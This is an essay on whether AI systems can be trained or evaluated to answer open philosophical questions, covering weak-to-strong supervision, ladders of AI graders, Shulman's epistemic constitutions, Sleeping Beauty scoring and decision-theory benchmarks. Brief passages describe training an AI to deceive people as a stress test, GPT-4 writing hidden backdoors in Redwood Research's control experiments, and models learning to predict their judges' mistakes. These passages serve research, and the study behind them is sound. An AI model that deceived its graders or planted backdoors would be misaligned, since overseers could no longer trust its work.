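A model would still learn mistakes that its judge makes consistently. Suppose a developer in the 1930s had trained a model on verdicts from logical positivists, who dismissed metaphysics by a rule that was easy to learn. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, the judge could mislabel one review but label similar reviews correctly, whereas a positivist would have rejected a metaphysical claim however someone reworded it. The model would have learned positivism, and every label would have been consistent with it. We don't know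 which of today's widely shared assumptions would mislead a model in the same way.

Philosophers' disagreements don't reveal an error that most of them share. Suppose 56% of a thousand philosophers favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, roughly the share in the PhilPapers survey among those who took a side. The majority is almost certainly right if each philosopher independently has a 56% chance of being right, but almost certainly wrong if each has a 44% chance, perhaps because the problem exploits some common confusion. The survey would show the same split in both cases.

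Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove something similar for a simple class of learners. They describe two worlds in which the judges give identical labels and a student trained on those labels gives identical answers, but the student is better than its first judge in one world and worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these worlds, but a limited number of correct labels can if they bear on the points that the judges leave unsettled.

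Philosophers do agree on some labels, such as that a particular argument is invalid. Checking a student's answers against these labels would show if it had gone badly wrong. But like the easy cases that both of the developer's evaluators got right, these labels may be of little use for judging how it handles the hard ones.

We also cannot calculate the recovered gap for open philosophical questions, because it requires the judge's accuracy, the student's accuracy and the ceiling, and all three are unknown. Even if we knew the judge's accuracy, the student's could vary widely. Suppose the philosophers are right about 60 of 100 two-sided questions, and the student disagrees with them on 20. The student gets 80 right if the philosophers were wrong on all 20, and 40 if they were right on all 20.

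Charikar and colleagues' result seems to offer a way round this, but it depends on the assumption that the student can represent the correct answers, which is a large part of what we wanted to find out. Anyone can measure the misfit between the student and the philosophers' ratings without knowing the truth. If all the assumptions held, a developer could infer that the student had improved on the ratings by at least the size of the misfit.

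Philosophers would also be judging unfamiliar material. They mostly practise on cases about ordinary people, while the most useful questions to ask a very capable model may concern things like the interests of merged minds. Jeon and colleagues' judges were in a similar position when they had to label distorted photographs, but nobody could tell afterwards if the philosophers' judgements had got worse.

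### Truth, or what philosophers would say

Suppose philosophers label 1,000 claims as true or false and get 100 wrong. A student model trained on these labels matches 900 of them if it reports the truth and all 1,000 if it predicts what the philosophers would say, so training favours predicting the philosophers. Burns and colleagues discuss this danger, and earlier theorists called a model that does this a *human simulator*.

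The experiments may understate how much future models will copy their judges' mistakes. The large models had never been trained to imitate small ones, and larger students copied less. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing. A base model trained on thousands of philosophy papers should already be good at predicting what a philosopher would say about Newcomb's problem.

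It is less clear that the same model represents which answer is true. Representing the truth helps a model predict text when the truth affects what people write. Most written sums are correct, so a model that can add will predict them better. When a common belief is mistaken, other writers often point that out, and a model can learn to tell the belief from the facts. On Newcomb's problem, able philosophers on each side argue that the other is mistaken. If the correct answer has made little difference to what they write, a model can predict their papers equally well without representing it.

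However, a model might work out the answer, as it does when it proves a new theorem. It might also notice that the argument for one side relies on an assumption that its defenders reject everywhere else. The weak-to-strong experiments don't rule out either possibility.

Burns and colleagues report one mildly encouraging result. They trained a simple classifier to read correct answers from a model's internal activity, and it was right 72% of the time. After they trained the model on a weak judge's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, close to the 82% that the model scored after full training on correct labels. So training on flawed labels can make correct answers easier to read from a model's internal activity, even if its outputs still contain the judge's mistakes. But the classifier itself had to be trained on correct labels.

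Researchers could test for imitation where philosophers are known to be unreliable. They could train a model on philosophers' verdicts about the trolley scenarios, along with the order in which each philosopher saw the scenarios, and then vary the order. If the model's verdicts shift as the philosophers' did, it has learned to predict philosophers. If they stay the same, the model might be judging the scenarios correctly, or it might be predicting what philosophers say on average.

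Burns and colleagues planned to align a model that could carry out alignment research, and weren't trying to answer open philosophical questions. They explicitly assumed that nobody would first have to solve hard philosophical questions about human values.

### Letting each model grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" that uses weak judges in stages. Philosophers design tests and grade AI models on how well they reason, and developers modify the models to get better grades. This should produce models slightly better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every stage, the graders are supposed to reward skill whether or not they agree with the conclusion, unless it is so absurd that something must have gone wrong. Developers could also build several ladders and trust the answers they converge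 on.

Another experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They placed two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, and each student, once trained, became the judge that labeled data for the next. In chess this worked considerably better than having the smallest model label data for the largest directly, especially for the largest students. Preliminary experiments on the language tests found only small improvements, and there were none on the preference task. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense because chess was the only setting where recovery fell as the gap between judge and student grew. Smaller steps help if the size of the gap was the problem, but on the preference task recovery was poor even when the gap was small.

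The ladder also passes on the graders' tastes. Suppose philosophers give slightly too much credit to essays that answer many objections. The first models would learn from the philosophers' grades to write such essays and to reward them. Each generation would push the next a little further in the same direction. No later grader could notice the drift, because each was selected for doing well under the previous standard.

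Grading skill instead of agreement protects the ladder from some of the philosophers' prejudices. But if equally skilful essays for one-boxing and two-boxing get the same grade, the grades don't train a model to prefer the right answer. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladders might never converge. He thinks it at least as plausible that a competent enough philosopher would see which moral theory is true, just as a competent enough biologist sees that evolution is true. But biologists could check their theories against fossils and living species, while philosophers often have only their intuitions, and it isn't clear why a ladder that rewards skill would improve those.

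### Whether good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write

The ladder depends on graders being able to assess work that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people generally can, giving the example that it is easier to recognize that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do it as well as he did. A commenter on the essay at Forethought replied that this is "not at all obvious", and the essay gives no other evidence.

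The premise is clearly true of some tasks. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can quickly confirm that 83 and 97 do by multiplying them. In chess, a beginner can tell that a grandmaster is the better player because the grandmaster beats her. But if two grandmasters disagree about a move, the beginner can't tell who is right by looking at the board.

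People may recognise Parfit's quality much as the beginner recognises the grandmaster's. Most of his readers knew his reputation before they opened his books. They can also see that he draws distinctions they would have missed, which is evidence of skill, but equally skilled philosophers have rejected his conclusions. A grader on the ladder has to compare two unfamiliar essays, both better than anything she could write, with no reputation to guide her.

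There is some evidence that this is hard. The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at spotting false claims, and the senior mathematician couldn't make sense of the AI-written paper on his favourite problem. Neither example is conclusive, since the listeners weren't experts and the paper may just have been badly written.

Researchers could test directly whether people can recognise work better than their own. They might ask 50 philosophers to solve problems in logic and probability that have known answers but require long written arguments. Each philosopher would then read pairs of anonymous solutions by people who had scored higher than she had, and say which was better. Picking the better solution in 70 of 100 pairs would be well above chance, since the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The most useful result would be how quickly graders' accuracy fell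 as the solvers became more skilled. If it fell to 50% a short way above the grader's own level, a ladder of judges, each grading work slightly above their own level, would need many small steps, and each would add errors. This experiment would cover only the parts of philosophy with agreed answers. Experts have also graded models' philosophical writing, but it's impossible to tell from their grades whether they recognised better work or merely liked it.

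A second experiment would test the whole ladder. Philosophers with no training in mathematics could grade mathematical arguments without seeing the answers. Developers would train a model on their grades, have it grade a more capable model, and repeat this several times before anyone checked the answer key. Burns and colleagues suggest something similar, with eight- or nine-year-old children supervising the strongest available models. Unlike the small models in their experiments, these judges would make human mistakes, which the final models could learn to imitate from the large amount of human writing they had read. If the last model were no better than the first, there would be little reason to expect the ladder to work in ethics.

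## Choosing ways of reasoning by their checkable record

A ladder of judges needs people at the bottom who can grade philosophy. Developers could avoid this need by testing ways of reasoning only on questions with known answers, then applying the most successful one to philosophy. Galileo defended his telescope in a similar way.

### Galileo's telescope

In 1610 Galileo saw points of light near Jupiter through his telescope and concluded that they were moons. His critics could reply that the telescope had created them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher reconstructed Galileo's answer in *Real Realism* (2001) and called it the *Galilean strategy*.

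*Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003) describes how Galileo argued for trusting the telescope's view of the sky. He first pointed it at distant buildings, whose details anyone could confirm by walking closer. Nobody who had seen it work in Venice worried that it would fail in London. Galileo then had to persuade people that the difference between the earth and the sky mattered no more than the difference between those two cities. He showed that people with ordinary eyesight could use the telescope to see details that only the sharp-eyed could see without it, including some in the night sky. He also catalogued changes in the heavens, which his contemporaries believed never changed.

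Magnus states the argument for any method, M:

1. M gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between what we can check without M and what we can't.
2. The usual reasons for thinking that this boundary affects M's reliability are mistaken.
3. So M gives correct answers beyond the boundary.

He thinks a sceptic can fairly demand another premise, that there is some positive reason to expect M's success to continue. We usually have such a reason with instruments. A microscope is the same object, used in the same way, whether someone looks at the date on a penny or at a single-celled organism. People can also make a series of metal grids, each smaller than the last, starting with one that is visible to the naked eye and ending with one that isn't. They know what each grid should look like, so they can check whether the microscope still works when the grids become too small to see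 unaided.

Magnus doubts that the argument works for Kitcher's own purpose, which was to show that successful scientific theories are true. Unlike microscopes, theories aren't physical objects made of the same material, so we need some other reason to expect successful ones to behave alike.

A language model uses the same parameters to answer questions about algebra and ethics, but this is only a weak reason to expect it to do equally well on both. A model is less uniform than a lens, which bends light from a tower and from the moon in the same way. A small model can become good at mathematics and remain poor at puzzles about knights and knaves.

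It is also hard to find anything in philosophy like the series of grids. One could try to make a series from Newcomb's problem by varying the predictor's accuracy. At 50%, both sides agree that you should take both boxes, but they disagree at every accuracy from just above 50.05% to 99%.

### Whether anyone can test an intuition

Robert Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, used the example of the telescope to argue against relying on philosophical intuitions. When critics asked whether the telescope itself had produced the mountains seen on the moon, the right response was to point it at something of known size and shape. Cummins called this test against known answers calibration, and argued that nobody can calibrate intuitions.

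In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe sets out why Cummins concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". Calibrating intuition means checking it against known answers. Those answers can't come from intuition, since that is what we are testing, or from experts' intuitions, which nobody has tested. Cummins also saw no point in testing people on cases where everyone already agrees. A complete theory of the subject would supply the answers, but anyone who had one could stop consulting intuitions.

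Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye specialist checks your vision with a chart, but relies on her own vision to know what is on the chart. Another specialist may have checked hers, but his vision needs checking too, and eventually somebody has to trust eyes that nobody has tested. Galileo's contemporaries also relied on their eyes to know the size and shape of a tower.

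This shows that Cummins asked for too much, but eyesight still has the advantage that we can compare it with another sense. If one person counts the stairs by looking and another counts them by touch in the dark, and both get 17, they have some evidence that both methods work, even if nobody has tested either. Irikefe rejects this kind of reply because touch needs testing too. I think that's too quick, since two unreliable methods would rarely agree on so exact an answer. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem have no second method like this.

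Jonathan Weinberg proposed a less demanding standard in 2007. He called a source of evidence *hopeful* to the extent that people can detect and correct its errors. Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, lists his four conditions:

- Other sources can corroborate it.
- It gives consistent results for different people and at different times.
- People can tell when it is likely to fail, as they can with eyesight in the dark.
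- There is a scientific account of how it works.

Weinberg thought that intuitions in logic and mathematics are "hopeful", meaning that their errors can be detected and corrected, but that philosophers use intuitions about strange cases in ways that leave errors undetected. In a later paper, *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy*, he argued that philosophers need scientific methods to find their own biases, though they needn't certify every intuition before using it.

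Perrin objects that eyesight doesn't clearly meet most of Weinberg's conditions. A colour-blind man and his friend can disagree about whether a fire engine is red, and people sensibly trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain vision. *Some hope for intuitions* (2010) argues that a source can provide evidence without being hopeful in Weinberg's sense. That may be right, but a developer choosing between AI systems still has a good reason to care about Weinberg's standard, because she would want somebody to be able to notice if a system's answers about population ethics were wrong.

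In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Weinberg and four colleagues suggested that people could test intuitions on part of a subject, then use a theory of how intuitions work to justify trusting them on the rest. They found no good way to do this at the time but thought one might emerge.

Irikefe believes reliability already carries over to philosophical cases, because people judge them with the same skill they use every day to tell whether someone knows something or has been cruel. In one such case, Paul Jones phones a hospital, hears that it has a patient called Mary Jones, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. He is right, but she is in a different hospital, and the patient he heard about is another woman. Researchers asked people in 23 countries and 17 languages whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital, and roughly 70% to 90% gave the answer most philosophers give, that he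 doesn't.

Such wide agreement is some evidence that the skill is common, though everyone could share a mistake. But Irikefe trusts intuitions only about cases that could easily happen in the actual world. He excludes cases where people split in two or travel by teleporter, and his limit would presumably exclude merged minds too. So even if he is right, he hasn't shown that we can trust intuitions about many of the questions people would most like an AI to answer.

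### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman would test whole ways of reasoning instead of single intuitions. He described how in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours:

1. Write rules of reasoning in ordinary language and have AI systems follow them. Anthropic already trains models on written principles in this way, with a model judging whether each response complies.
2. Measure how the rules affect accuracy on questions with known answers, and choose a set that is as small and simple as possible.
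3. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until honest answers get through and deceptive ones don't.
4. Use the rules on harder topics, including philosophy.

Shulman's rules include considering whether you would accept an argument if it favoured the other political side, and stating your hypothesis before you see the data. He points out that rules like these can make a large, measurable difference. Perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results, and Shulman says those studies replicate about as often as they should.

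Shulman wants a small set of rules because a large one, such as a petabyte of text, could simply list the answers to every test question. The deception test would reveal other weaknesses. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had recently tried something similar in programming. They had GPT-4 write code with hidden backdoors, then compared procedures for getting useful code without letting a backdoor through. Shulman described the results as incremental progress.

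Shulman also responds to the worry that exam questions are too unlike philosophy. Developers could test whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 would predict quantum mechanics. This is a better test for the purpose than algebra because the evidence then was suggestive but far from decisive, so a system would have to reason well without proof.

But history doesn't provide many such tests. As Shulman notes, a model corrected on its predictions about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons exist, so the two questions aren't independent. With few questions, a useless set of rules can score well by luck. Suppose developers try 100 sets of rules on 30 yes-or-no questions about past discoveries, and each set has a 50% chance of being right on each question. If their errors are independent, the best set will typically get about 22 of the 30 right.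 Developers could detect this by testing that set again, but they would need questions they hadn't already used.

### The 2026 version

In July 2026 Bentham's Bulldog restated the idea as "the Carl plan". Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different *epistemic constitution*, a stated set of reasoning policies. The constitutions might differ on how much weight to give intuitions, how much to value simplicity over fit with the data, or whether to trust intuitions about particular cases more than intuitions about general principles. Developers would find out which AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it philosophical questions.

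Most of Shulman's examples are rules against bias and selective reporting, which nearly all philosophers would accept whatever they think about ethics. In his restatement, Bentham's Bulldog goes further and wants the checkable record to settle matters that philosophers dispute, such as how much intuitions should count. He omits two of Shulman's safeguards, the preference for simple rules and the deception test, but suggests another, combining the views of several AIs with successful constitutions so that the oddities of one wouldn't decide everything.

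Shulman's claim for his own version is fairly modest. He expects reasoning that follows well-tested rules to be "better than the way that we do it naively", probably by a lot. That seems plausible. For example, if philosophers had to restate each case in different words before judging it, and a machine enforced this rule more strictly than people do, the wording effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found might shrink. However, philosophers could become much more consistent and still get most open questions wrong.

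The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked which philosophical controversy AI might resolve. Shulman was reluctant to name a current one because any example would offend somebody, so he gave two historical ones instead. Scholars paid by kings once argued that God had given monarchs the right to rule. Others argued that women should be barred from certain professions because they wouldn't want to enter them, but if that were true, there would be no need to bar them. Both arguments depended largely on a factual claim or a bad inference, so better reasoning would have helped.

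Many current moral disputes probably contain mistakes like these, and an AI that exposed them would do a lot of good. But careful one-boxers and two-boxers agree about the facts of Newcomb's problem, and each side's argument is valid. Shulman also observes that "we've liked how society has adjusted its values" in response to better reasoning. But people tend to approve of the changes that gave them their own values, so they would probably have liked the result even if some had been mistakes.

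### Dai's doubts

Shulman had outlined the idea a year before the interview, in his 2023 discussion with Wei Dai. He said that science and prediction markets correct their mistakes, though imperfectly, and that AI could make such processes far cheaper and apply them to every subject at once, including philosophy. Developers could check answers for consistency, have AIs cross-examine one another, and use test questions and forecasts. If this worked, he expected people's views to converge strongly.

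Dai replied that he hadn't seen enough detail to judge. He said that a lot of new ideas in philosophy and AI safety don't work out, and that people tend to be overconfident about their own. He also thought that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy does, and that the two don't appear to use similar methods, so he would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. He would discount Shulman's optimism until he saw a reasonably detailed account.

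The interview supplied some of the missing detail, particularly about how to choose rules and make them hard to exploit. It did less to answer Dai's main doubt. Predicting quantum mechanics from the evidence of 1900 would show that a system can reason well with weak evidence, but that prediction can be checked against experiments physicists later ran. Dai was asking about questions for which nobody knows what experiment would settle them.

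### Constitutions that tie

Imagine two constitutions that differ in one rule. When a well-supported principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, Constitution A requires keeping the principle and Constitution B requires keeping the intuition. Both require believing a reliable measurement over either. Most people find it obvious that a clock ticks at the same rate however fast it moves. Relativity implies that it doesn't, and experiments agree, so both constitutions lead to the right answer. They will lead to the same answer on every question where a reliable measurement is available. But if a well-supported principle implies that a billion mild headaches are worse than one death, A requires accepting that conclusion and B requires rejecting it.

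If the two constitutions were certain to give the same answers on the checkable questions, the record can't favour either. Someone who thought before the test that A was 70% likely to be the better guide to ethics should still think so afterwards, even if both scored 99%.

Developers could try to break the tie by hiding the measurements and asking what each constitution would have led people to believe in 1900. A would do better on moving clocks. A defender of B could reply that people have experienced headaches but never clocks moving at close to the speed of light, so moral intuitions may be more trustworthy. A defender of A would then need the positive reason that Magnus asks for, which the result about clocks doesn't provide.

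She might propose Constitution C, which follows principles in physics and intuitions in ethics. C would match A on every question about physics, with or without the measurements. Shulman's preference for simple rules would favour A, because C contains an exception, and scientists have good reason to distrust exceptions that make no difference to any test. But if moral intuitions are better guides than physical ones, the exception is correct, and the developers would have rejected the right constitution by choosing the simpler one.

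This is a practical form of the generality problem, because A and C describe the successful method differently and only one of them supports using it in ethics.

### Sleeping Beauty

On some philosophical questions, two constitutions would tie even in an experiment with recorded results. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to one such question, the Sleeping Beauty problem.

On Sunday, researchers explain the experiment to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep until the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, giving her a drug in between that erases her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is or how the coin landed. Each time, they ask how confident she is that it landed heads. What should she say?

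*Halfers* say 1/2 because the coin was fair and waking up gives Beauty no new information about it, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. *Thirders*, including Bentham's Bulldog, say 1/3 because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Ordinary forecasting is unlikely to distinguish halfers from thirders, because forecasters don't usually have their memories erased and face the same question again. But developers could run this experiment with a language model that has no memory of its other conversations. They would toss a coin, start one new conversation after heads or two after tails, ask the same question in each, and grade the answers with the Brier score, as in forecasting.

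Let *q* be the model's confidence in heads. Each answer costs (1 − q)² if the coin landed heads and q² if it landed tails. After tails the model answers twice, and the developers have to decide what to do with the two penalties. If they add them, the expected penalty for each toss is

½(1 − q)² + ½(2q²) = ½(1 − q)² + q²

which is lowest at q = 1/3. If they average them, it is

½(1 − q)² + ½q²

which is lowest at q = 1/2. The table gives the totals for 1,000 tosses, of which 500 land heads and 500 land tails.

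| What the developers do with the two penalties after tails | Total for a model that says 1/2 | Total for a model that says 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 375 | 333 |
| Average them | 250 | 278 |

Lower is better, so the thirder wins if the developers add the penalties and the halfer wins if they average them. Both rows use the same coin tosses and answers. Running more tosses wouldn't change this, and neither would replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one, which also favours 1/3 when added and 1/2 when averaged.

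A thirder can defend adding the penalties by saying that Beauty forms a belief each time she wakes, so a mistake on Tuesday counts as much as one on Monday. A halfer can reply that there was only one coin toss, and that Beauty shouldn't be penalized twice for being wrong about it just because the researchers woke her twice. To choose between the two methods, the developers have to decide whether to measure accuracy per awakening or per experiment, which is essentially what halfers and thirders disagree about.

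The experiment can still rule out most possible answers. Whichever method the developers use, a model that said 5% or 90% would do badly, and any answer below 1/3 or above 1/2 does worse than some answer between those two values. But the experiment can't rule out 1/3 or 1/2, the two answers that philosophers mainly defend.

### Where the reasoning starts

Good rules of reasoning also need starting judgements to work on. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that a constitution might not be enough in ethics without the right intuitions. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people test their moral judgements against general principles and revise either or both until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls was responding to the worry that moral judgements contain "irregularities and distortions". But the result still depends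 on the judgements people began with.

When evidence is plentiful, a contest on checkable questions does little to select among these starting points. Suppose two AIs use Bayes' theorem perfectly, but one begins 90% confident in a true theory and the other 10% confident. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of the theory, then after ten observations the first is 99.99% confident and the second 99.1%. Their scores will be almost identical. Suppose they also start equally far apart on a moral theory, but find only one relevant argument, which doubles the odds. One ends up 95% confident and the other 18%, a gap the developers could not have predicted from the contest scores.

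Harder tests with less evidence would better reveal poor starting points, which is another argument for Shulman's test from 1900. But those would mostly be starting points about physics and technology. An AI could have excellent hunches about which theories of matter will succeed and still have terrible hunches about whether it is bad to create people in agony.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that training for superintelligence might improve an AI's intuitions in general. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and he expects a superintelligent AI to be free of such biases. That would help with questions such as how much to spend on saving 2,000 people compared with 200,000. But someone who denies that a billion headaches could be worse than a death may understand how large a billion is and still think that no number of headaches would be enough.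 The AI would have to find out whether her intuition is a bias or an insight. And if moral practices could develop in several equally correct directions, as Carlsmith thinks possible, no contest could identify the right starting point.

Combining the views of several successful AIs wouldn't correct an intuition that all of them had picked up from the same human writing.

### Two ways to improve the plan

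In the comments below the 2026 essay, readers discussed two amendments, one of which was to add philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. These cases would be a useful test because a model following an unusual constitution may well disagree with that answer, though Cummins saw no point in testing people on cases where everyone agrees. For example, a constitution that gave no weight to intuitions might lead a model to favour average utilitarianism because it is simple, and developers could reject the constitution for that reason.

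This would rule out some constitutions that do well in mathematics and science. But developers should be wary of using small differences in score to choose between those that remain. If two constitutions agree with people on 97 and 99 of 100 cases, the one with 97 may have done worse, or it may have been right where people were confidently wrong, as logical positivists might have been about some cases in the 1930s. The constitutions of halfers and thirders could also both pass every case, because people disagree about Sleeping Beauty and the test would only include cases where they agree.

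The other amendment came from a reader who thought the plan relied too heavily on extrapolating from examples with known answers. People can also ask whether a rule of reasoning seems plausible in itself. For example, we can see without test results why the rule about reversing political sides should help. We could also adjust the rules if philosophy differs from science in some important way, which we can't do with a contest on checkable questions.

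This could break ties that more testing would not. But people would judge plausibility with their own philosophical intuitions, and having to rely on those is partly why they wanted help from AI. Halfers, for example, would find it plausible to count by experiment, and thirders to count by awakening. Still, people with opposing views on ethics may agree about many general rules of reasoning, and a dozen rules are easier to examine than thousands of verdicts.

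They would also be less tempted to favour rules that suit them if they had to choose before knowing where the rules led, much as some journals accept studies before seeing the results. Someone who approved a rule in advance might learn that an AI had used it to conclude that a billion headaches are worse than a death. She couldn't dismiss the rule as something her opponents had designed to win the argument. But she might still be right to abandon it, because a conclusion that seems clearly wrong can be good evidence against the rule that produced it. The constitutions disagree about how much such evidence should count.

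## Testing philosophical reasoning directly

If developers can't choose between constitutions based on results in other subjects, they can examine how a model does philosophy. They have no answer key for its conclusions, but they can check its proofs, compare its judgements of arguments with those of experts, reword a question to see whether the answer changes, and look at where different models agree.

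### Proofs in population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Many proofs in the field show that several claims that each seem obviously true can't all be true. The short proof below, adapted from an argument that Derek Parfit made famous, compares three populations on a scale of well-being where any life above zero is worth living.

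| Population | Who is in it | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| B | The same 1 million people at 101, and 199 million others at 1 | 300 million | 1.5 |
| Z | The same 200 million people as in B, all at 2 | 400 million | 2 |

Many people find all of these claims plausible:

1. B is better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living.
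2. Z is better than B, because it has the same people, more well-being in total, and perfect equality.
3. If Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. Z is not better than A, because 200 million lives that are barely worth living are not better than a million excellent ones.

The first three claims imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the fourth, so at least one of the four is false. A programmer could write this proof in Lean in a few lines, and nobody could reasonably dispute the result. But people can disagree about which claim to reject. Average utilitarians reject the first, because the average falls from 100 to 1.5. Total utilitarians reject the fourth, because the total rises from 100 million to 400 million. Some philosophers reject the third. Someone could also reject the second by arguing that no gain in equality makes up for losing all the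 best lives. Each of these responses is consistent, so Lean can't be used to determine which is correct.

A model that is good at mathematics could search for new conflicts of this kind and have Lean check each one. This would be useful because a philosopher who learns that her views conflict has to revise at least one of them. However, people may learn nothing from a valid proof, so someone has to judge which proofs are worth having. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for making social choices can always respect both a minimal form of individual liberty and unanimous preferences. If a model proved that no AI system could satisfy those two conditions plus three more, Lean would accept the proof, but the result would follow trivially from Sen's.

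### Questions like Newcomb's problem

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Of these, 407 are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. According to Epoch AI, a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created DTBench, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

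A capability question might be what two theories recommend if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. *Evidential decision theory* treats a choice as evidence about what is in the box. On this theory, the expected payoff is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both, so it recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends taking both. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on all of this, and a developer could train a model on such questions with RLVR.

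Attitudes also seem to vary with capability, which is harder to interpret. Oesterheld and colleagues published an earlier dataset of this kind in December 2024. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports their finding that models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to take one box, as were models that did better on general benchmarks. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic found a similar trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7: more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

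By early 2026, the leading models had mostly converged on the same answers to the best-known problems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that they took one box in Newcomb's problem, answered 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, and chose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, but it also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box but, on the usual reading, recommends against smoking, because smoking is evidence that you have the lesion. So the models weren't consistently following either theory.

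A third theory, *functional decision theory*, fits both choices. Under this theory, people should choose as if they were setting the output of their reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including inside a predictor's forecast. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred this theory in all 100 attempts. A model that holds this view would often look like an evidential decision theorist on questions that only contrast the evidential and causal answers.

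Some attitude questions are also poor measures of attitude. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that Alice's program will make an agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no in all four attempts, which the test counts as the causal answer. But someone who rejects causal decision theory could also say no, for instance because Alice might want her agent to behave that way.

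The trend towards one-boxing among more capable models would be some evidence that one-boxing is correct if greater ability made a model more likely to find the right answer and nothing else pushed it towards one-boxing. But philosophers, who are also capable, slightly favour two-boxing. Newer models may have been trained on more of the online writing that favours one-boxing, or their developers may have rewarded answers in that style.

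Training can change a model's view of decision theory. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After reinforcement learning on versions of this game played against a twin, Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct, even when the question was abstract. This training rewards choices, so the change is not a sign that Kimi had found a better argument. Attitude questions can reveal such changes but not whether a model has moved towards the truth.

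### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a test. It contains texts that defend a position, mostly on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and 951 critiques of those texts. Experts gave each critique an overall score and also rated it from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target.

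One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three experts who rated this critique gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique between 0.95 and 1. A reader can see that Claude's rating of the first critique was a mistake without knowing whether anyone can derive morality from facts.

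Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, and gave more weight to mistakes where the expert saw a large difference. Random ratings scored 0.173, GPT-4o scored 0.146, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better. This is some evidence that general ability helps models judge philosophical arguments.

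Giving a model time to reason before it answered made little difference. Ten pairs compared a model with and without extended reasoning. The reasoning version did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, and the differences were mostly small. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't generalize to conceptual questions.

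That guess may be right, but the comparison isn't a good test of it. In several of the pairs, the same model answered with its reasoning switched on and off, so both versions had the same training in mathematics and code. The ranking also contains a hint in the other direction. o3, a reasoning model, scored 0.094, and GPT-4.1, which is not one, scored 0.127. OpenAI released them within days of each other in April 2025, but they differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the reasoning training caused the difference in scores.

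Comparing raters gives some indication of how far we can trust the experts' ratings. On 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. In a separate test on 52 critiques, up to six people rated each one independently and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Almost all of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Three remained large, including one about how compelling an intuition was. In another case, the raters came to agree about how strong a critique was while holding opposite views about its conclusion.

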